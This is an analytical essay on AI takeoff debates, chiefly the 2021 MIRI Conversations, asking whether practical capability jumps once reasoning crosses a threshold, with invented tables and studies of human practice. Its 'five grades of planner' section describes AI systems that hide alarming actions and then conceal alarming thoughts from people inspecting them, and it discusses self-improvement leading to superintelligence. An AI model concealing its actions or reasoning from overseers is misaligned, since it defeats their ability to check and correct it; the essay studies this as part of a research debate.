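# Whether capability rises discontinuously with the depth and quality of reasoning, and what that implies for AI takeoff

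## What does it mean for capability to depend discontinuously on reasoning?

AI takeoff is the passage from AI about as capable as a person to AI far beyond any person. Researchers disagree about how long it would last and how much warning would come before it. Much of that disagreement is about how a system's practical capability, meaning what it can get done in the world, depends on its reasoning. Capability might rise in step with the depth of reasoning, or it might stay low until the reasoning is good enough and then shoot up. In September 2021 Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a funder of AI safety research, wrote that the main crux was "the topology of the space of cognitive systems" and what it implies about takeoff. In this picture, every possible mind is a point on a landscape, with similar designs close together. The landscape might slope gently, or it might have a pit, so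 that a mind that gets close enough to the rim falls in and keeps going. Tallinn attributed the pit view to Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how to keep advanced AI under control. The other camp, as he understood it, could accept a pit in the limit but expected a slow and messy descent with many chances to steer.

Tallinn was commenting on a debate in progress. MIRI had set up a series of online chats between its own researchers and people from other organisations, and Yudkowsky took part in nearly all of them. *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* lists other participants, including Carl Shulman of the Future of Humanity Institute, Rohin Shah of DeepMind, Richard Ngo, who had since moved to OpenAI, Ajeya Cotra of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center. Nate Soares and Rob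 Bensinger of MIRI also contributed, as did Beth Barnes and Holden Karnofsky. MIRI (2021) published the log of Yudkowsky's argument with Christiano on 22 November 2021. The last logs were online before a public question session on 2 March 2022, which *AI views and disagreements AMA* (2022) announced. The logs are nearly unedited, and people try out positions in them on the spot. The participants ran no experiments, but the logs show fairly exactly where the two sides disagree.

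MIRI summarises the two sides as "soft" and "hard" takeoff. Christiano argued that the technology behind artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work) essentially existed already in systems like GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and that developers would scale it up over the coming decades, with its impact growing gradually and predictably. Yudkowsky argued that nobody yet knew how to build AGI, that its arrival would probably take people by surprise, and that it would then very quickly become capable of saving or destroying the world. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, traces the dispute to 2008, when Yudkowsky debated the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson expected AI to arrive like the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution, with each invention giving the next inventor a place to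 start.

Deep reasoning means building and revising a model of a problem over many dependent steps in order to solve cases unlike any seen before. Shallow heuristics are learned rules that work on familiar cases without such a model. In 2021 Yudkowsky described GPT-3 as shallow, a great mass of interacting memorised patterns, and suspected that more layers of the same design would not be enough for AGI. Tallinn doubted that everyone would accept this division. He guessed that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, would see pattern matching at every level of abstraction and think GPT-3 lacked only power. Even if deep and shallow are two ends of one scale, capability could still jump somewhere along it.

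### How present systems reason

A language model is a neural network trained on an enormous body of text to predict text, and it writes by making these predictions one after another. This first stage of training, called pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Developers then refine the model, and the refinement that matters most for reasoning is reinforcement learning on checkable answers. The model attempts problems in mathematics or programming, an automatic check marks each attempt right or wrong, and training strengthens whatever led to the right ones.

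A chain of thought is the intermediate working a model writes out before it answers. Test-time compute is the computation spent on a problem after training, through longer chains or more attempts. Bengio and colleagues illustrate what a chain of thought adds with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until it is ground, and stays dry until it is drowned. A model without a chain of thought answers "a sugar cube" and then has to explain away sugar being white. A model with one tries a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, identifies where the pencil and the candle fail to fit, and chooses the coffee beans. This is a reasonable small example of revising an understanding of a problem, but it is only one riddle, and Bengio and colleagues add that reasoning systems also produce irrelevant or circular chains.

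No one in the 2021 chats had such systems to examine. Bengio and colleagues report that, over the year to early 2026, improvements came increasingly from post-training and from compute at the time of use, and less from model size alone. So "more compute" can now mean a longer pre-training run, more reinforcement learning, or more thinking per question. A jump in ability plotted against one of these may be an ordinary gain when plotted against total compute.

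### The slide, the edge and the fall

Tallinn's first sketch of the pit combined two mechanisms. He wrote that the discontinuity could come from recursive feedback, in which an AI improves its own design and then uses the improved design to improve it again, or simply from turning up the settings of a machine-learning experiment. Yudkowsky replied that these were separate propositions. He was confident that a sufficiently capable mind can climb to superintelligence, far above the human level. He gave only a "maybe" to the claim that, before that point, there are also stretches where adding parallel hardware or training time is enough to raise performance a lot. Neither claim implies the other, though the two events would come close together in time if a stretch of fast scaling happened to include the point where self-improvement takes hold.

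Tallinn proposed separate names for the stages, Yudkowsky added one, and they settled on three. The "slide" is a stretch in which an AI method scales to surprising abilities. The "edge" is the level beyond which the system's self-improvement keeps raising its capability. The "fall" is the rise to superintelligence that follows. Yudkowsky's view left largely open how fast a slide goes and whether the system reaches the edge in the middle of one, but it strongly implied that a system that slides far enough goes over the edge.

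Yudkowsky admitted he was vaguer about where the edge lies. He thought a mind well above the level of John von Neumann, the mathematician used in these discussions to represent the top of the human range, would clearly be past it. Von Neumann himself very likely would be too, if he could run trains of thought at high speed, read his own source code and test changes on copies of himself. Yudkowsky was steadily less sure about minds below that level, though he could imagine the process starting from something in some respects less intelligent than a person, if its parts were easier to test and replace than a brain's.

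Tallinn pressed Yudkowsky on how long the rise in capability would take. Yudkowsky answered that he did not expect it to take years, though he was comfortable with months or perhaps a couple of years. If it took much longer, he wondered why a technique that scaled better had not appeared and started a new rise. Tallinn had also attributed to him the view that an AI would transform the solar system within days. Yudkowsky applied that timing only to the period after superintelligence, not to the start of the rise.

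No calculation supports these judgements, and they are hard to test because nobody has said when the slide begins. Yudkowsky noted that if disaster struck on Tuesday, a gradualist could avoid being refuted by saying that the slide had begun in 2011 with DeepMind. The same ambiguity makes his own estimate hard to test. If the slide began with GPT-3, it has lasted six years as of late 2026, about three times his outer figure. Someone who dates it from the first reasoning systems of late 2024 gets about two years, and can say that a better-scaling technique started a new slide, as he suggested. Tallinn had already made a version of this objection. AI seemed to him to have been stuck on the slide for years if not decades, which was some evidence that the slide is not very steep, though he warned that the comparison had many confounders.

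### Three relations, each smooth or abrupt

"Capability depends discontinuously on reasoning" can easily slip into "AI progress is discontinuous", and from there into "the world will change overnight". Those are different claims. Between a developer's budget and a changed world lie at least three relations:

- from compute or training to reasoning skill;
- from reasoning skill to practical capability;
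- from practical capability to effects on the world.

Yudkowsky drew much the same distinction when he criticised Christiano's essay "Takeoff Speeds" (2018). He argued that the essay's conclusion holds only if there is no unsmooth stretch in "the tech curve, the cognition curve, or the environment curve". An abrupt stretch in any one curve can make overall progress abrupt, but a slow stretch further along can hide it.

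In an example with invented numbers, a developer keeps doubling its training compute. After each doubling, it gives the system a reasoning test, then a set of real software projects, and then counts how many such projects businesses entrust to the system.

| Training compute (units) | Reasoning test score | Projects finished without help | Projects that businesses hand over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 1% | 0% |
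| 2 | 45 | 2% | 0% |
| 4 | 50 | 3% | 0% |
| 8 | 55 | 40% | 1% |
| 16 | 60 | 55% | 3% |

Reasoning skill rises by five points with every doubling, but practical capability jumps. The first three rows would lead an observer to expect the system to finish 4% of projects in the fourth, and it finishes 40%. The effects on the world still rise gradually, because businesses have to satisfy auditors and wait for existing contracts to expire. Where the abrupt change appears depends on the assumptions. If a regulator licensed such systems only once they finished half of all projects, adoption might jump in the last row, after a doubling that had added fairly little to capability.

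A discontinuity here is a gain much larger than the earlier trend predicts for the same added time, compute or skill. This meaning has little to do with continuity in mathematics. Yudkowsky granted that some step in any process is continuous if one looks closely enough, but argued that the step people care about may still jump. A threshold is a level of reasoning below which further improvement adds little practical capability and above which it adds a lot. In the table, the threshold lies between scores of 50 and 55.

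Discontinuity is a stronger claim than disproportionate returns to deeper reasoning, though the two are easily confused. Even without a threshold, a mind that reasons half as deeply as a task needs may achieve much less than half as much. Suppose capability grew with the cube of reasoning skill. Half the skill would then bring an eighth of the capability, but a 10% gain in skill would always raise capability by about a third, so a developer who had watched the curve for a while could predict the next stretch. In the table, by contrast, the 10% rise from 50 to 55 multiplies the number of finished projects by more than thirteen, while the rise just before it multiplied them by one and a half, so a developer who extrapolated from the earlier rise would not expect the jump.

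The dispute about reasoning concerns the middle relation, from reasoning skill to practical capability. Yudkowsky expected an abrupt rise in capability, because he believed in a general core of reasoning and saw the small differences between human and chimpanzee brains as a precedent. Christiano expected each doubling of scale to make systems somewhat more useful. He thought the key question was whether the first version of a technology arrives before or after the point where it would be a very big deal, and he expected it to arrive somewhat before. Test scores alone cannot settle the dispute. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", in which performance on tests before release often seems to overstate practical usefulness because the tests leave out much of the complexity of real tasks. This gap is equally consistent with a threshold that systems have yet to cross and with a smooth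 rise in usefulness that runs lower than the scores suggest.

Christiano and Yudkowsky also had different effects on the world in mind. Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Yudkowsky answered that output might go on growing at 5% a year until the day an AI killed everyone. He offered DeepMind's protein-structure programs as a milder case. AlphaFold 2, unlike the original AlphaFold, was good enough to start replacing other ways of working out the shapes of proteins. But he thought neither had changed much outside the laboratory by 2021, because scientists could already design a vaccine in a day and bureaucracy took up the rest of the time. If he is right about that, economic output is a poor way to detect a jump in reasoning.

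Whether progress shows a jump also depends on what goes on the horizontal axis. If the developer in the example doubles its compute once in the first year and three times in the second, the test score rises by five points and then by fifteen. Plotted against time, the score shows a break in the trend, even though the relation between compute and skill has not changed. Uneven effort explains a good deal in the history of technology. Guns started out worse than crossbows and improved over centuries. Powered flight came abruptly, in part because so few people were working on it that one small team could make several of the needed advances in quick succession. Nuclear fission differs because a chain reaction does not sustain itself until enough conditions hold at once, and no amount of extra effort would have produced a bomb that worked a tenth as well a year earlier. Yudkowsky named fission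 among his precedents for AGI. Christiano replied that AI would by then be an industry with trillions of dollars of accumulated research behind it, in which developers would already have found and sold the weaker versions.

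## Why might half-developed reasoning be of little practical use?

Suppose that a new packaging machine in a factory keeps jamming and that none of the usual fixes works. An engineer who gets it running has to think up possible repairs, use her understanding of the machine to predict what each repair would do, and notice when one of them has made matters worse. If she could do only two of these three things, the machine would probably go on jamming. The argument that half-developed reasoning achieves little generalises from cases like this one, and it has four premises:

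1. Some important tasks are beyond any system that only recombines familiar patterns.
2. These tasks need search through plans that nobody has tried, a model of the world that predicts where each plan leads, and repair of errors along the way.
3. A system that lacks one of these abilities fails at the tasks, however good it is at the other two.
4. The same abilities serve a great many different tasks.

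If all four premises are true, a system that acquires its last missing ability goes from failing at nearly all of these tasks to succeeding at many of them. A modest improvement in reasoning then brings a large gain in practical capability. Without the fourth premise, the gain would be limited to packaging machines.

No one in the 2021 chats stated the argument in quite this form. Its parts come mostly from the September conversations between Ngo and Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky asked readers of those conversations not to call any one idea in them his main argument, because he had chosen his points to answer Ngo's questions and would have made different points to someone else.

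### What familiar patterns can do

Yudkowsky asked Ngo why a book of regulations is so much more unwieldy than a hunter-gatherer, and answered that the world is complicated, so even a simple goal takes complicated behaviour. A book would need an unmanageable number of rules to list the right action for every situation, but a mind that can look at the situation, model it and search for an action doesn't need the list.

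Deep learning could in principle write the book, because training adjusts a network a little after each attempt and can run for an enormous number of attempts. But this works only where that many attempts are feasible. Yudkowsky's usual example of a very powerful task is designing machines built from molecules. He told Tallinn he strongly suspected that this task requires imagination, because it is impractical to simulate the molecular world perfectly and train on a trillion tries.

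How many tasks are like this is a separate question. Yudkowsky conceded to Ngo that a shallow system might prove the ABC conjecture, a famous problem in number theory, by memorising huge numbers of proof patterns and searching very deeply, without ever understanding mathematics as people do. He also allowed that shallow patterns might overlap and recombine until they produced a system that could design molecular machines but never learned to think about people. He did not expect this, but he considered it one of the more plausible miracles that anyone could name in advance.

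Thane Ruthenis, in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* (2023), argues that a system either has general intelligence or lacks it, with nothing in between. A commenter replied that logic, mathematics, planning, strategy games, language and art had each once seemed to need some core of generality, but had all turned out to break down into parts like any other technology. This record counts against the first premise, though less than it might seem to, because most of these fields offer plenty of examples or easy practice, and Yudkowsky too would expect patterns to do well there.

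Ruthenis's account of language models shows how general learned patterns might become. A model told that the made-up word "vulpnftj" equals −1 and asked for 3 plus vulpnftj answers 2. It has almost certainly never seen the word used as a variable, but it has learned a routine for variables with a blank where the name goes. Above that routine is a more general one for solving equations, and above that is one for doing mathematics, with similar hierarchies for physics, philosophy and literary criticism. Ruthenis thinks the models do everything by filling in the blanks of routines they already know, and never build a new routine while they work. He was describing the models of 2023, before developers trained them to reason at length, and his complaint that their ideas all felt stale has dated more than his account of the mechanism.

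Tallinn guessed that Amodei would see pattern matching at every level. That view starts from almost the same mechanism but reaches a different conclusion. A system with no pattern for this packaging machine may have one for faults that appear only when a machine has warmed up. A more powerful system would have still more general patterns, so it could deal with stranger jams, and no single increase in generality would matter much more than the last. Ruthenis grants that a large enough tree amounts to general intelligence in the limit, but he suspects that it is a ruinously inefficient way to get there, so the disagreement is partly about efficiency. The discussion got no further in 2021 because Amodei was not part of it and Yudkowsky declined to argue the details with Amodei's company, Anthropic, which he did not trust enough.

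### Why one missing part might spoil the whole

Yudkowsky supported the second and third premises with what he called coherence. A trader who swaps five apples for some item, the item for two oranges, and the oranges for four apples has lost an apple and gained nothing. Each swap might look reasonable on its own, but together they are inconsistent. In a long, correct calculation, by contrast, many separate thoughts branch off and meet again, and the result is still true and still about numbers. No part of the brain checks each thought against all numbers. Instead, the thoughts follow local rules that together produce a consistent whole. Yudkowsky compared them to the photons in a laser, which all point the same way although nothing enforces this at every point.

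Yudkowsky's laser comparison suits the threshold view even better than his use of it suggests. A laser gives off only weak, disordered light until its power supply passes a certain level, and then the beam appears. Yudkowsky did not mention this threshold and used the laser only to illustrate how the parts line up. Physicists can calculate when a laser will start to produce a beam, but nobody can calculate the equivalent point for a plan.

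The third premise also needs more than the observation that the abilities work together. Suppose each of the three has a strength between 0 and 1, and the chance of finishing a task is the product of the three strengths. A system with 0.9 for search, 0.9 for its model of the world and 0 for repairing errors finishes no tasks. Each increase of 0.1 in its ability to repair errors then adds about eight percentage points, until the system finishes 73% of tasks when that strength also reaches 0.9. The system becomes useful gradually, even though it was useless without the last ability. If all three strengths rise together from a low level, capability grows with their cube, which is steep but predictable. Capability jumps only if the missing ability arrives suddenly or the tasks give no credit until that ability is already strong.

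Ngo challenged this point because he thought a system could have a little of the ability to reason about causes and effects in pursuit of a goal. Yudkowsky replied that the amount mattered less than the facilities a system needs to have any of it. In the sixteenth century, making one mRNA vaccine would have been nearly as hard as making a hundred million, because either would have required the whole of modern biotechnology. If reasoning also needs most of its machinery in place before it works at all, the third premise looks good. But the history of vaccines also gives Ngo's view some support, since inoculation against smallpox saved lives long before anyone could make an mRNA vaccine.

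The evidence from animals is also mixed. Yudkowsky pointed out that no animal consists of only a visual cortex, which fits the idea that parts of a mind are useless on their own. But he also described how a cat catches mice without, as far as he knew, any general imagination. Success and failure adjust many parts of its brain, which end up working together to catch the mouse. A cat is a half-developed planner by human standards, but it can still feed itself. Yudkowsky thought the more explicit search in human thinking was part of the reason people have spaceships and cats do not, so his claim has to be about tasks like building spaceships.

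Ngo described a half-developed AI that would still be useful. It has learned to run scientific experiments that last hours or days, and it is very good at finding patterns in the results. If it runs for a week or a month, it forgets what it is doing, because nobody trained it to remember for that long. Yudkowsky doubted that the AI's memory would be limited to the durations it was trained on. As he recalled, an earlier language model called Transformer-XL was trained on passages of about 380 tokens, or word fragments, and could then handle about 4,000. This tenfold increase did not surprise Ngo. A similar increase would turn days into weeks, which is a large improvement but still leaves a stage at which the system is useful but limited.

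### Is half a repair worth anything?

A system that cannot fix the packaging machine may still save the engineer a morning by listing twelve likely causes, because she can do the rest herself. The argument that a system has little practical value if it fails at the whole task therefore assumes that nobody is there to help, and several of the critics object to this assumption.

Ajeya Cotra wrote that she did not expect AI systems to become discontinuously more general, or deeper thinkers, by stumbling on "a deep core of intelligence". This surprised a reader, who thought the ability to automate AI development was such a core because it would make many other abilities far easier to get. Cotra replied that the coding models of the time already automated some parts of a researcher's work a little, and that she expected later models to automate more parts and harder ones. She thought this might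 happen quite fast, but she did not expect a long period of little progress followed by a sudden jump. She distinguished the discovery of a new core of intelligence from gradual improvement in the cores that people already know about.

Ngo made a related point about evolution. Some inventions that are easy for engineers, such as the spinning wheel, are very hard for evolution to reach, and with a little help from people, animals might have evolved in quite different directions. People can similarly fill the gaps in an AI that is not fully general.

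Yudkowsky's answer depends on which tasks one has in mind. He was interested in acts large enough to stop other people from building an AI that destroys the world, and he thought these needed engineering well beyond human ability. If no human could have thought of a plan, a human engineer cannot supply the part that the AI leaves out. An AI that saves her a morning is not much of a step toward such an act, though it is plainly a step forward by the ordinary standard of practical capability. A system might be worth a great deal of money for years and still contribute nothing to the tasks Yudkowsky cares about, so both he and Cotra could be right.

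Rohin Shah's view was closer to Yudkowsky's than Cotra's was. In *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures*, a log that opens with emails from November 2021, he agreed that plans with a very large impact require forecasting, weighing consequences and finding ways round obstacles, and that a plan made without these soon goes wrong. He also agreed that long lists of shallow heuristics were unlikely to be enough. But he expected the heuristics to become less shallow smoothly until they produced such plans, while he thought Yudkowsky expected a sharper change. Of the numbered premises, Shah accepts the first two almost entirely but rejects the idea that the last part arrives all at once. He gave no mechanism for the smooth improvement in that email, and Yudkowsky gave none for the sharp change. Shah wished the debate had spent more time on whether narrow AI could do useful research on AI alignment,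 the problem of making AI pursue the aims its developers intend.

### Five grades of planner

Yudkowsky came closest to saying where the sharp change lies when Tallinn asked him how an AI that plots openly would turn into one that conceals its plots. He answered by describing five kinds of planner. Tallinn, who wanted something he could explain to an ordinary machine-learning researcher, compared most of them with existing techniques.

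| Grade | What the planner does | Tallinn's comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Repeats behaviour that worked before | A learner with no model of the world |
| 2 | Finds quite new actions that will work for reasons it has never seen play out | Tree search, which tries out branching sequences of moves, over a model of the world |
| 3 | Makes plans that span more than one round of a game | A deeper search that keeps its state between rounds |
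| 4 | Hides actions that would alarm people | A search whose model of the world includes people |
| 5 | Hides thoughts that would alarm people who can inspect them | None; he did not know how to program an example |

Yudkowsky saw the sharpest differences between grades 1 and 2 and between grades 4 and 5. The step from 3 to 4 seemed nearly trivial to him by comparison. A system that can already imagine new plans and carry them across many rounds only has to learn that people exist and how they react. The step from 4 to 5 also requires it to model its own thoughts as something other people can see.

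The step from grade 1 to grade 2 is the relevant one for the value of half-developed reasoning, and it is much the same as the step from shallow heuristics to deep reasoning. Tallinn had asked about differences in the type of thinking, and Yudkowsky answered in those terms. He did not say how much more a grade 2 system could get done, so his answer does not predict a jump in capability at that step.

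MuZero suggests that imagination may not make much difference at first. It is a DeepMind program that learns a model of a game and uses it to look ahead, and Yudkowsky agreed with Tallinn that it counts as imaginative in this sense. It had already crossed the step from 1 to 2 by the time of the chats and was extremely good at board games, but it did not disrupt the economy. Yudkowsky's explanation was that MuZero does not generalise its models much and may need to see something happen before it can plan along that path. That explanation is sensible, but it makes the argument depend on having a broad enough model of the world rather than on having imagination, and a model can become broader gradually.

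### One set of abilities for many tasks

Yudkowsky argued for the fourth premise by telling Ngo that a system trained to drive red cars very well could drive blue cars with little or no change, because the two tasks have so much in common. He thought that tasks as different as proving theorems, chipping stone handaxes and manipulating people also share far more than they seem to. People can design cars, for example, even though they have no part of the cortex specialized for it, as they do for vision.

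He also expected training to find the shared abilities. A hard problem contains many subproblems, and it is easier to solve them with overlapping, consistent patterns that carry over from one to another than to solve each separately. Many kinds of search will find such patterns before they find a separate trick for every subproblem. Selection adds to the effect, because developers look for programs that do many different things, and a program that is good at making its plans coherent will tend to pass more of their tests than one with a trick for each. In a later session between Ngo and Yudkowsky, he said that although the human brain is large, he thought the coherence in it is simple, and that a simple pattern can generalise very widely.

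Ngo suspected a bias in the other direction, that people tend to lump separate abilities together when nobody knows how they work. Yudkowsky agreed that someone who knew nothing about eyes, ears, or the brain areas that serve them would be too quick to assume that any thinking being must both see and hear. Ngo also pointed out that human generality may have a special cause. The genome is too small to pass on what the parents know, so each child has to relearn nearly everything, which favours a brain that can learn anything. Neural networks do not start afresh in this way. Yudkowsky accepted both points but kept his conclusion. Together, the two points leave the fourth premise plausible for people but uncertain for machines.

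Ruthenis goes further than Yudkowsky did. He compares general intelligence with Turing-completeness, the ability to carry out any computation given enough time and memory. A computer either has this ability or lacks it. Ruthenis thinks human thought is universal in the same way, because people can build new abstractions without limit and use pen and paper to work around the limits of their memory. He describes general intelligence as a generator of heuristics, a component that quickly finds good rules for an environment it has never seen. He says that he speaks only for himself and that Yudkowsky and his allies may disagree with this framing.

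The comparison has two weaknesses. First, the commenter noted that the threshold for Turing-completeness is so low that some very simple systems pass it. If thought is similar, AI may have crossed its threshold long ago, perhaps with the neural networks of the mid-1990s, and everything since has been ordinary improvement. Second, universality in principle has little to do with practical capability, because a universal machine can be too slow to be useful. Ruthenis himself quotes the point that some algorithms solve intelligence in theory but need computers bigger than the universe, though he uses it against language models.

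The commenter also asked what Ruthenis would expect to see if there were no such threshold. Ruthenis answered that animals would differ more in their kinds of thinking, and that people would often be unable to understand them. Someone would watch an octopus do a series of things that clearly benefited it and have no idea why they worked. In fact, he argued, people always seem able to work out what an animal is doing. He deserves credit for making a prediction, but this observation only supports the idea that human understanding is very broad, and does not show that the breadth came all at once.

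Ruthenis expects a jump in the mechanism when the general component forms, and a jump in capability slightly later. The component might start with little computing power, and the older heuristics might override it most of the time. People had modern-sized brains for many thousands of years before they built cities. The second jump depends on his further assumption that developers already give their systems far more computing power and training than a minimal general intelligence would need. The component could use all of that once it appeared. If he is wrong about the surplus, practical capability could rise slowly even if a system either has general intelligence or lacks it entirely.

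### A gap, and whether the world will cross it soon

Nate Soares moderated the chats, and he noticed that some of Ngo's questions kept sliding past Yudkowsky. Ngo would ask why there should not be systems half as frightening well before the frightening ones. Yudkowsky would answer that his view allowed for odd, half-general systems that hung around for a while. Soares thought this left something unsaid, because the answer already assumed that such systems were not really general. In September 2021 he wrote down two claims that, as he understood Ngo, Yudkowsky was confident of and had not explicitly supported:

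- There is a qualitative difference between AI systems that can end the period of acute danger, for better or worse, and earlier systems that in some sense do not much matter.
- Developers will cross this gap "the day after tomorrow", in a world much like the present one, and not in a world where everyone is ten times richer and the major governments have AGI projects of their own.

The first claim is the threshold argument applied to the tasks Yudkowsky cared about. Nearly everyone in the debate accepted that a sufficiently intelligent system would plan coherently, but Soares saw that the claim needs this to be true of the least intelligent system that can make a difference. He added that the claim could be false if there is no deeply general core of intelligence, if developers don't find it, or if the important events happen before they do. On Ngo's behalf, he offered the success of GPT-3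 as evidence for one of these possibilities. He guessed that Yudkowsky's confidence came less from the theory of planning than from trying to picture concrete plans for saving the world, and finding that every plan that might work needed a system close to the dangerous kind.

The second claim is about dates, which none of the four premises cover. Yudkowsky told Ngo that he mostly expected the stage of strange, roughly human-level AI to last less than five years, but he was estimating how long the stage lasts, not when it starts. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Abram Demski debated when it starts in *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025). Demski largely agreed with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI advances very quickly in the late 2020s. Benson-Tilsen wanted to show that AGI was not extremely likely within ten years. He thought people working to reduce existential risk were putting too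 much of their effort into plans that help only if AGI comes sooner than that.

His doubts were partly about whether language models are capable of original thought. If they lack some ingredient of it, AGI may be a long way off, because nobody knows how long that ingredient will take to find. But a missing ingredient would also make a sudden arrival more likely, since the rest of the system would already be in place when somebody found it. Someone can therefore doubt that AGI is near and still expect it to arrive abruptly.

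Someone can also expect the next kind of AI to differ sharply from the present kind without accepting all of Yudkowsky's conclusions. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Steven Byrnes considers the next paradigm of AI. He expects severe problems in controlling it, and he doubts that developers could solve them by using AIs to help supervise other AIs. Yet he is less pessimistic than Yudkowsky. He lists three apparent disagreements between them, about the analogy with evolution, what it means for an AI to have preferences over outcomes, and how narrow the target is for a developer trying to give an AI good aims.

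### Which parts can experiments test?

Yudkowsky and Ngo agreed on a rough test for the first premise. A system that has only memorised shallow patterns should fail on an example slightly outside its training data. As an illustration, Yudkowsky wanted to say that GPT-4, then unreleased, might learn to multiply 27 by 18 but be unable to find the area of a rectangle 27 metres by 18. He partly withdrew this because Codex, OpenAI's programming model, had already shown that the two abilities were very close together.

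Ruthenis explains why the test is hard to run in general. If a model plays a new game well, the game may just resemble ones it already knows. A more convincing achievement, such as inventing a new science on the spot, would come only from a system that was already dangerous. Researchers could still run useful experiments between these extremes. They could invent several board games with rules so unusual that knowing chess or Go would hardly help, keep the games secret, and have each year's models play them against people who were also new to them. Small gains every year would favour Shah, while several years of hopeless play followed by sudden competence would favour Yudkowsky, unless the models' general skill had jumped that same year for some ordinary reason, such as a much larger training run.

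The third premise is easier to test, because researchers can remove individual abilities from a working system. They could give a capable AI a set of long engineering tasks and forbid it to revise earlier steps, or allow it to consider only one plan. A drop in success from 70% to nearly nothing would suggest that the abilities depend on each other as the argument requires, while a drop to 50% would suggest that they don't. Researchers would also need to weaken each ability gradually, because removing it entirely wouldn't show whether there is a threshold. To test the fourth premise, developers could train a system intensively in one field and measure how much it improves in distant ones.

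None of these experiments would directly test the idea of a deep core of reasoning, and Ngo doubted that the idea was clear enough to test. In the public discussion quoted by Shah and Yudkowsky, he compared it with the theory of self-organisation, which is too loosely defined outside special cases to yield reliable predictions. Because Yudkowsky had found his idea so hard to explain, Ngo asked for impressive predictions made in advance, which would help to distinguish a precise concept from an evocative metaphor. Yudkowsky replied that this was the wrong standard, because we don't test calculus by whether it discovers a planet, but check whether the planets move as a particular calculation assumes. Ngo agreed about calculus, but pointed out that its application to mechanics is so well defined that it leaves little room for confusion. Ngo's argument is stronger, because Yudkowsky had told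 him that people would need homework exercises to grasp coherence, and that he had not worked out what the exercises should be.

Deep reasoning might be as powerful as Yudkowsky believes and still matter less than he expects, because shallower systems could change the world before it arrives. Something similar happened with AI that improves itself. In their later session, Ngo reminded Yudkowsky that he had put great weight on it in 2008. Deep learning had since made rapid progress without it, largely because developers found that they could get results by using thousands of specialised chips on a problem. Yudkowsky maintained that his argument about self-improvement had been right, but that something else had happened first. Ngo answered that such an argument implicitly assumes that nothing else will come first and make it much less relevant, and Yudkowsky agreed.

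## Can many hours of poor practice replace fewer hours of good practice?

Someone who plays fast chess online every evening for ten years may still lose to a teenager who has spent two years reviewing her losses with a coach. Perhaps only practice above some level of quality builds the skill. A learner could then practice poorly for many hours with little improvement, and improve fast once the quality rose. The same might be true of a mind that reasons badly. More training, time and attempts would then help it very little until its reasoning improved.

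Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed whether a shallow system could do science by sheer volume. Yudkowsky tried to picture a scientist that thinks "10,000 shallow thoughts per minute instead of 1 deep thought per hour". He could not rule it out, but it would have surprised him. He said GPT-3 had read more widely than a person at the 10th percentile of intelligence, but this breadth did not make up for its lack of that person's depth. He took a similar view of what he called publication factories, which he thought produce many plausible papers and very little real progress. Ngo pointed out that this makes the view hard to test, since a narrow AI whose papers passed peer review would not count against it.

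Suppose one learner practises for 10,000 hours at quality 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, and another practises for 1,000 hours at quality 0.9. Which learner ends up more skilled depends on how much skill an hour of practice at each quality adds.

| What an hour is worth | 10,000 hours at 0.3 | 1,000 hours at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Its quality | 3,000 | 900 |
| Its quality squared | 900 | 810 |
| Its quality cubed | 270 | 729 |
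| Its quality, but nothing below 0.5 | 0 | 900 |

The patient learner wins easily if quality and quantity simply trade off, but he builds no skill if hours of quality below 0.5 count for nothing. He also loses under the cubic rule, which has no threshold, so finding that a little good practice beats a lot of poor practice does not show that a threshold exists. A better test is to raise quality slightly and measure how much more skill each hour builds. If a learner's quality rises from 0.45 to 0.55, each hour builds 22% more skill under the simple trade-off and 83% more under the cubic rule. Under the threshold rule, an hour that built nothing now builds more than half as much as a perfect one.

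### What studies of human practice measured

Ericsson, Krampe and Tesch-Römer (1993), in *The Role of Deliberate Practice in the Acquisition of Expert Performance*, studied violinists at a music academy in Berlin. They defined deliberate practice as effortful work, usually designed by a teacher, on the parts of a performance that most need improvement. They asked the students to estimate how much they had practised alone at each age. By 18, the best violinists had practised alone for about 7,400 hours on average, the good ones for about 5,300 and those training to be music teachers for about 3,400. All three groups spent similar amounts of time on music each week, but the two stronger groups practised alone for about 24 hours of it and the future teachers for about nine.

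This suggests that the kind of practice matters. It is weaker evidence on whether poor practice is worthless, because the future teachers were accomplished violinists too. The figures also depend on the violinists' memories of their childhoods. *The Role of Deliberate Practice in Expert Performance* (Macnamara and Maitra, 2019) repeated the study and found that the best violinists had practised no more than the good ones.

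Skill is easier to measure in chess than in music, because chess players have ratings based on their results. *The Role of Domain-Specific Practice, Handedness, and Starting Age in Chess* (Gobet and Campitelli, 2007) surveyed 104 players in Argentina. Those who became masters had needed about 11,000 hours of practice on average, but the fastest took about 3,000 and the slowest more than 23,000. Some players had practiced for more than 25,000 hours without becoming masters. If quality could substitute for quantity and nothing else mattered, the fastest master's hours would have been nearly eight times as good as the slowest one's. Better practice could explain some of that difference, but so could ability or an earlier start. The players who never became masters still gained something from their hours, since a serious tournament player who falls just short of master would easily beat a beginner.

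*Deliberate Practice and Performance in Music, Games, Sports, Education, and Professions* (Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald, 2014) pooled 88 studies. Differences in accumulated practice accounted for about a quarter of the variation in performance in games, about a fifth in music and in sport, around 5% in education and about 1% or less in the professions. These percentages describe differences between people, not how much of a person's skill comes from practice. If everyone had practised for the same number of hours, practice would account for none of the variation, even if nobody could play a note without it. Ericsson objected that many of the studies had counted group training and other activities that did not meet his definition of deliberate practice. His objection was reasonable, since combining hours of different quality would obscure the relation between good practice and performance.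 But a definition of good practice can easily become circular. If practice that fails to improve people is reclassified afterwards as not deliberate, no result could count against the theory.

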